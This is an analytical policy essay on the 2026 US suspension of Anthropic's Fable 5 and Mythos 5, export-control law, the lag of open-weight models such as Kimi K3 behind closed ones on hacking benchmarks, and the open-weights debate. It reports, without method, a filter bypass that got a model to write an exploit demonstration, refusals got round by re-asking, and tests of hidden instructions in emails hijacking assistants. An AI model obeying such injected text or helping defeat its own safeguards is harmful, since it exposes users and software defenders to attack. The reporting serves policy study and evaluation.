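Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, bypassed those filters and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the matter on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent the same day. Jassy added that he was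 worried about every leading developer's models.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the company's version of the next day, from a source at Anthropic. The government telephoned at 1 p.m. and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5.21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own staff, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

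Officials gave a different account, and one said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and claimed that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. Officials were already angry that Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to a foreign telecom company they linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic replied that the company had cut off that customer without needing to be threatened. Anthropic also said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. The company was meanwhile fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting, though Sacks denied any connection.

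Anthropic's evidence that the bypass was minor is fairly strong. The company tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the questions that defenders normally ask. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Lutnick's letter contained no evidence against it.

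The government's best argument was about the model behind Fable 5's filters. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A small hole in the filters might therefore lead to something much worse, and officials could not know within a day how far the hole went. This was a reasonable case for a short pause, but it became weaker once Anthropic and the government had examined the report together.

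### What changed before the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been free to fix the problem first, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, could do the same things.

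On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed unavailable until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. It returned to users worldwide the next day.

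Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests, which Anthropic passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department had found the earlier safeguards inadequate, but its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong.

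The company also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about new bypasses, and computing power for research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for how serious a bypass is. The scale has four measures:

- How far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models.
- How many kinds of attack it works for.
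- How much effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack.
- How easily other people could find the technique.

The first of these is marginal risk under another name, and on Anthropic's evidence the Amazon bypass would have scored very low.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

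The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, and a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the military-intelligence rule an odd choice, because it does not obviously apply to a Canadian programmer in Seattle and Lutnick did not say what military use he was trying to prevent.

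A more basic doubt is whether a customer of a hosted model receives an export at all. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An Anthropic engineer who works with the weights receives the technology, but a customer receives only answers. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

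The government could reply that distillation lets a rival extract much of a model's ability through its answers, so access eventually amounts to release. But the rules do not count giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though an expert can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that an answer is controlled technology if it contains information necessary for building, say, attack software. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all answers only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

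Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, asked a federal court to overturn the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The government withdrew the order a week later, which left the case largely moot.

### The 2025 control on closed weights

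A control on the weights themselves would have had a firmer legal basis, and the United States had briefly adopted such a control. In January 2025, under President Biden, the Commerce Department added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to its list of controlled items. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, officials considered the amount of computation used in training a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

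| | ECCN 4E091, January 2025 | The order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Weights of any closed model above the threshold | Two named models |
| What needed a licence | Sending the weights abroad | Any foreign national's access, even to the hosted service |
| Main exemptions | Open-weight models; most exports by companies from the US and certain allies | None at first |
| How the government imposed it | A published rule | A private letter |

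Under the exemption for open weights, a developer might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign company, but not to publish them for everyone, including that company. Exempting weights that were already on the internet made sense, but the exemption seems to have covered a model's first release as well, which is the last point at which a licence could keep the weights from spreading.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which also restricted chip exports, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". That August the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the country should export open-weight models rather than ban them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Ten months later the administration imposed a much broader control on a model whose weights had never left its developer.

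### What export law can do once weights are public

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. As with encryption software in the 1990s, a licence cannot recall copies already abroad. American export rules also generally exempt software that is widely available.

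Restricting access to computing power is more promising. The largest open-weight models need many expensive chips to run and more to retrain, so limits on selling or renting chips can hold back some of the people who have the weights. Similarly, BIS's 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule* required a cloud company that helped certain foreign customers train a model above the threshold to ask whether the customers planned to export it. If they did, the company had to apply for a licence or tell them that they needed one.

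Such limits constrain governments and large companies more than individuals. They might stop a foreign army from running a thousand copies of a huge model, but a criminal can run a small one at home. They also give Washington some influence over Chinese developers that use American chips, but not over what those developers have already published.

Requiring a licence before publication would be the most effective control, but it could face the free-speech objections that courts raised about encryption code. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit looked for clear licensing criteria, but Lutnick's letter explained only how to apply for a licence.

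### A model that could be switched off

Supporters of gating can point to how quickly Anthropic acted. Nine hours after the government's first call, nobody could use Fable 5, and when it came back, every user got the repaired version. No one could have shut off Kimi K2.7 or replaced it for every user. If Amazon had found a way to unlock all of Mythos 5's hacking ability, a shutdown that fast might have prevented serious attacks.

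The episode is much weaker evidence that a government will use this power well. Officials withdrew a model over something that cheaper models still on sale could also do. They also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to repair software. By 30 June Anthropic had restored it only to a group of American organisations and was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. Rozenshtein noted that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

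The order also fits poorly with the theory that safety rules protect the leading companies. Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, but this intervention hurt Anthropic while its competitors kept selling. Amazon, which raised the alarm, had invested at least $13 billion in the company. But Anthropic had helped make the government's case by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the security researcher Peter Girnus says that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

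### Depending on one company and one government

Fable 5's customers had no warning and no chance to object, whereas the FCC's telephone rules had let customers complain about a disconnection. In June, American customers such as law firms lost the model as suddenly as any foreign spies using it would have. Vercel, which resells access to AI models, told its users that it did not know whether Fable 5 would ever return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Legion said in its lawsuit that each day of the order disrupted its product and operations.

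Most customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. None seems to have announced a move to another supplier, and 18 days gave them little time to rebuild their products around one. The longer-term effect may matter more. William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push buyers towards other countries' products, even inferior ones, and encourage those countries to improve them. He gives encryption and commercial satellites as examples. But he also thinks loose controls let dangerous technology reach hostile states, and he sees no good answer.

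Axios reported that losing the models had weakened allied governments' cyber defences. Dario Amodei sat beside President Macron at the G7 summit in France on 17 June and reportedly urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. In the United States, Dean Ball, who had worked briefly in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish". He said he had no words for an administration that favoured selling advanced chips to China but wanted to ban Britain from the best American models.

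Using a second American company protects a foreign customer from Anthropic's decisions but not from the US government's. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported. A downloaded model avoids both risks if it is good enough for the work. An essay in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the resources to build frontier models, and that many cannot afford to depend entirely on proprietary ones. They will build on open models, the essay continues, so shutting down American open-weight development would probably send them to Chinese ones.

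A better procedure would meet some of these objections. Days before the order, Amodei had called for giving the government power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it wanted a transparent process based on technical facts. A law could let officials suspend a hosted model at once but require them to show their evidence within a few days and let the developer and its customers challenge it. That would keep the main safety advantage of gating and give American customers a hearing, though foreign customers, such as a hospital in Lyon, would still depend on a decision made in Washington.

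## Kimi K3 and how far open models trail closed ones

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 came back on sale, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and on 27 July it published the weights. This gave foreign customers a new strong model that Washington could not switch off. K3 came close enough to the best American models to raise the practical question of how long the open–closed lag is. This lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a capability first reached by a closed one, and it limits how long any head start for defenders can last.

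### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that in blind tests by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But blind tests measure which answers people like, and a model can do well on them without being reliable on long jobs.

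Kimi K3's file takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least twelve of them just to hold the model. The security firm Irregular ran K3 on its own machines for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and put the number of active weights at 104 billion, under 4 per cent of the total. The model uses only those weights at each step, which reduces the computation needed for each answer but does not shrink the file. Most small organisations would have to rent K3 from a cloud company.

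The licence targets those cloud companies. Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to K3 if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. Very successful products must also display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to a company's internal use. The restrictions protect Moonshot's income rather than the public, since the only term that addresses misuse is a requirement that users obey the law.

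### How to measure a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as an open model on the same index to when the open model's weights became public. By this measure, K3 was 95 days behind. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

The measured lag depends on which dates are used. Moonshot had been selling K3.1 Pro through its own service since 23 October, and using that date would cut the lag to 52 days. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and the closed score it had matched was 93 days old. Closed developers may also have had equally good models in private for some time, which would not show up in a public comparison.

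The choice of tests matters more. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of tests for every generation of models, because each test reflects the time when it was made. Once a test becomes easy, open and closed models both score near 100 per cent and the lag seems to vanish.

Trend lines are also an unreliable way to predict the gap. In June, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on one popular index in *Prediction* and found that the gap would close on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on 3 December.

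The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a statistical method from school examinations, which treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, 800 points, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success at a task by ten. If a task's difficulty matched DeepSeek's capability, DeepSeek would have an even chance of success and GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's score was similar to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

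### The British study and the American one

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which compared two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older closed ones. The first part gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, from beginner to expert level, such as breaking a cipher or exploiting a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind.

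The second part, "The Last Ones", was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Together these results gave AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The headline figure understates the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even at release.

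At list prices, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are both open models. An attacker using a weaker but cheaper model can therefore afford more attempts. Safeguards made little difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again.

AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it had not tuned its setup to get the most out of them. It also treated the network results as weaker evidence, because they came from fewer tests and because a model that stalled might have lacked either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so real ones could be harder to attack. AISI also warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the big jump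 that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag and AISI's of 4 to 7 months conflict less than they seem to. CAISI's figure is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released two months before GLM-5.2, and covers software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning as well as hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the newer model level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, but with Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on hacking. That makes the lag about six months overall and four on hacking, and the hacking figure agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks.

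CAISI also used tests that developers had not seen. DeepSeek's own choice of tests made V4 Pro look only two months behind. On competition mathematics, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CFR points out that DeepSeek admitted in its technical paper to trailing by three to six months.

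The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability and has found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a lag of six to seven months in October on Epoch AI's separate hacking index.

| Source | Open model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months |
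| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects tested | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Nearly 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | General | 95 days |
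| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |

The sources disagree on whether open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in other work. For planning, a lag of three to eight months is probably a reasonable assumption, but a more precise estimate would be hard to trust.

### Kimi K3 against the best closed models

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3's hacking ability before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relied mainly on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and earns points for each stage it reaches in turning it into a working attack.

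| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on "The Last Ones", in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The 76 per cent figure comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 scored 32 per cent without completing an exploit because the earlier stages also earn points. For instance, it could crash a program but could not take it over, as most attackers want to do.

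Even a single complete run is worrying, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, ten attempts give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Failed attempts might alert the defenders of a real network, but the simulation had no alarms. One success is also too few to estimate the rate confidently.

The testers switched off the American companies' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure what the models could do. That was the right way to compare capability, but the results overstate the difference for a criminal, who gets the American models with those filters on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Kimi K2.5 had similarly refused few dangerous requests.

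Irregular's results were similar. K3 was the first open model to solve one of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had done so by the end of 2025, and closed models first did in early 2026. K3 solved none of the firm's hardest tasks, which involve finding new flaws in real software.

### Has an open model caught up with Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. If open models trail by AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months, an equally good open model would arrive between August and November. With the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months, it would arrive between October 2026 and February 2027.

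K3 was released just before the earlier window opened and clearly fell short of Mythos Preview, which had scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. By October, GLM-5.3 was much closer, scoring 160 on Epoch's hacking index, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 and 165 for Mythos Preview. The best closed model by then scored 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

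Kimi K3.1 Pro followed K3 and is the same model with much more training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored 64 per cent on an independent hacking index, up from 41 per cent for K3. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent of the tasks and K3 solved 33 per cent. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, but it could still have matched a model from April.

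The forecast therefore looks roughly right, and an open model at Mythos Preview's level may already exist. Neither Franzen's comparison nor Moonshot's statement confirms this, because neither compares K3.1 Pro directly with Mythos Preview. Running K3.1 Pro through the joint British and American tests would give much better evidence. Even if an open model took a few more months to match Mythos Preview, open-source maintainers were on course to need years to fix the flaws Anthropic had already reported.

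### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got better at exploiting flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in later training, so it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

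The test gave each version of the model a program's source code and a short hint, and allowed three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the version trained with them solved 81 per cent, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. That might slow an attacker a little, but someone who can make more attempts would recover much of the loss. The result supports the earlier suspicion that hacking is harder to filter out than virology.

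When Moonshot introduced the model, it said it aimed not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). This is a generous marginal-risk rule because its baseline includes closed models. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, yet under this rule that model's existence could help justify giving everyone an open model nearly as good. Moonshot could also point to an open rival, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which by Moonshot's count solved 85.7 per cent of the same tasks (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

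Still, Moonshot measured the model with and without the cuts and published both numbers, which outsiders can try to check. An American law could require the same of American companies but would not apply to Moonshot.

### The distillation accusations

On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that Kratsios said the company had hidden its activity from Anthropic and had reached export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that releasing a model openly did not excuse stealing American intellectual property, and raised the possibility of sanctions.

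Anthropic had earlier reported that three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach, so someone would have to connect the accounts to see the pattern.

The dates are a reason for caution about the claim that K3 came from Fable. Fable 5 had been on public sale for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3, three of them in June and the rest in July. Its answers could have improved the last stages of K3's training but probably came too late to affect pretraining. Distillation from older Claude models would fit the timing better.

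The lag also depends on how much Chinese companies rely on distillation, the copying of answers from American models. If they rely on it heavily, American developers can lengthen the lag by policing their own services, and a model offered only to approved users should be harder to copy than one on public sale. Gating a model delays the companies less if they rely mostly on their own training. Moonshot credits K3.1 Pro's gains to a large increase in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, though a company accused of copying would naturally stress its own work.

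Stout argues that the accusations describe fraud and smuggled computing, not a danger of open weights, and that the company whose service is being copied is best placed to stop the copying. This argument is persuasive about theft but does not answer the safety worry, because a model's danger does not depend on whether its developer obtained it honestly.

### What an American limit could reach

The most direct limit, a ban on American companies publishing strong weights, would have achieved little in late 2026. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed frontier, while China's K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. An attacker who could not get Ergo would have downloaded K3.1 Pro instead. A ban would matter only for an American model clearly more dangerous than anything already available, such as Mythos Preview when it was new.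 Restricting only such models would also leave nearly all American open developers free to compete.

Another proposal was to stop American companies from using Chinese models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. A ban would do little for safety, because criminals and foreign armies would keep using K3 while law-abiding firms stopped, including security teams that rely on open models in an emergency.

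Such a ban would also be hard to write. Stout explains that adding Moonshot to the Entity List, the government's list of restricted foreign buyers, would limit what Americans could sell to the company but not stop anyone from downloading its free model. Emergency sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The government could more easily bar its own agencies from buying services built on Chinese models.

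That narrower rule is defensible. CAISI tested whether hidden instructions in emails and documents could hijack models working as office assistants. GLM-5.2 resisted better than other Chinese open models but worse than the American closed models. An agency handling sensitive records could reasonably require a model to pass such a test, and a rule based on the test would also exclude an American model that failed.

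Stout thinks a general ban on open models would give a few American firms a legally protected market. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that those firms' chief executives were unlikely to lobby against open models unless they saw them as serious competition. Mozilla itself promotes open models, and executives could also lobby because they really fear the models are dangerous. But a ban that leaves attackers with the weights and removes a cheaper competitor is not justified, because a narrower rule would protect people just as well.

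### Chips and the supply of open models

Limits on chips take effect earlier than limits on weights, because a company that cannot train a model has no weights to publish. Stout doubts that chip limits work for long and calls them expensive speed bumps. He cites a study of a 2007 American rule on exports to China. The study found that the rule at first reduced imports of the targeted goods, but also led the affected Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents. Chinese companies are now replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, which are perhaps a generation behind.

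A delay could still be worth having if defenders use the time. The accusation about Thailand also shows that chip controls can't only limit hardware shipments, because a company can rent computing abroad without importing a chip.

Chip controls may also have encouraged open release. Stout quotes Dean Ball, the critic of the Fable order who now works at OpenAI, as saying that China's open-weight strategy is partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls". Companies short of chips cannot serve the whole world from their own data centres, but they can release their weights and let customers supply the hardware.

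Customers who don't want to depend on Chinese developers have some Western alternatives. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, less than two months after Meta released Muse Spark Open. In Switzerland, according to Mozilla, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The Swiss model is more open than K3, but it isn't part of the race to the frontier. None of these models reduces the risk from K3.1 Pro, because its weights will stay in circulation however good the alternatives become.

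China's government has the most control over the next Kimi. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and that other open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

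Like the American rule of January 2025, the draft does not restrict weights that are already published. It may go further than that rule on first releases, since even simpler licensing lets an official refuse. But it is unclear whether a general model like K3.1 Pro, which can exploit flaws among many other things, would count as a restricted tool. If not, Moonshot's own promise is the main limit on what it publishes next.

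## The July 2026 open letter and the rules proposed since

Eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, 25 companies and other organisations asked Washington not to respond by restricting open weights. They had some reason to worry. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was almost certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. In a letter to the Commerce Department that month, Senator Cotton's office warned that Chinese models might contain backdoors, and that defence contractors were writing military software with tools from Cursor, whose coding agent was based on Kimi.

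### What the signatories want

Nvidia organised the letter and published it on 24 July. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories make seven main claims:

1. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and America faces a similar choice with AI.
2. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on a strong open model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task.
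3. Open weights increase competition among model developers, and also among companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications.
4. Customers can control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier.
5. Nobody can control released weights, and altered copies are hard to trace, but defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models.
6. Closed models can also be breached or fail unnoticed, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. More people can test and improve open ones.
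7. Distillation is an ordinary technique. Targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying.

They want the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They think any protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

The claims about cost, competition and control are the strongest, and hardly anyone in this dispute rejects them. The security claims are a good argument against a total ban, which would take useful models away from defenders. But the signatories discuss cyberattacks and never mention biological weapons, where having the same model as the attacker helps a defender least. They also don't explain what should happen to an open model that is clearly more dangerous than anything already available.

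Most of the original signatories make money when models are cheap and many companies run them:

| Main business or purpose | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers, cloud computing and business systems | Nvidia, Dell, Microsoft, IBM |
| Developing open-weight models | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Mistral, Reflection, and Meta, which earns its money from advertising |
| Software and online services | Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx |
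| Hosting or comparing models | Hugging Face, Arena |
| Investing in start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
| Minerals | Mariana Minerals |
| Nonprofit work and lobbying | The Linux Foundation, Mozilla, American Innovators Network |

More than 270 organisations had signed the letter by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The longer list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Amazon, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. It also includes Comcast, the cable company that the FCC once ordered to stop interfering with BitTorrent.

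### Why OpenAI signed

OpenAI and Google, which both sell mostly closed models, did not sign the letter at first but added their names over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Greenberg, a reporter for DIGIT, quotes Sam Altman as wanting America to win "both in open source and proprietary models". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, pointed out that Google already published the weights of its Gemma models.

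OpenAI was also warning policymakers about powerful open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the company complained about distillation and wanted open releases to happen within a national framework, which it had not spelled out. An OpenAI spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness", but showed why the government needed to be able to evaluate new models quickly.

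These positions are compatible, since a company can oppose a hasty ban and still want the government to test the strongest models. Signing the letter also didn't commit anyone to publishing weights. Holding both positions suited OpenAI, which had its own open model to protect and would gain from action against Chinese companies that copied its closed ones. Until OpenAI says which open releases its framework would stop, its signature is poor evidence of what it would support.

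### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks and others accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business. Dario Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He conceded that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect his company from competition. But it would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

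Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. It hardly matters to him whether such a model is open, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. He also worries about misuse by criminals and terrorists, which is harder to prevent once weights are public. He proposed three measures:

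- **Chips.** America should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling.
- **Distillation.** The government should deter industrial-scale copying, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.
- **Testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo tests before release for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for signs that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

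He accepted the signatories' points about access, competition and customer control. He disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted tests to settle both questions. He thought testing would work only if it were global and included China.

Amodei did not say what should happen when an open model fails a test. Better filters would not be enough, so the developer would have to retrain the model without the dangerous knowledge, if that is possible, or withhold the weights. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should publish an advanced model.

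In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander noticed this gap. He pointed out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so supporting only harmless open models could soon mean opposing the best ones. Masnick (2026) was harsher in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accusing Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. That accusation is unfair, because the rule would exempt most open models. But for a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, mandatory testing might well amount to a ban on open release.

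### The federal tests and their exemption

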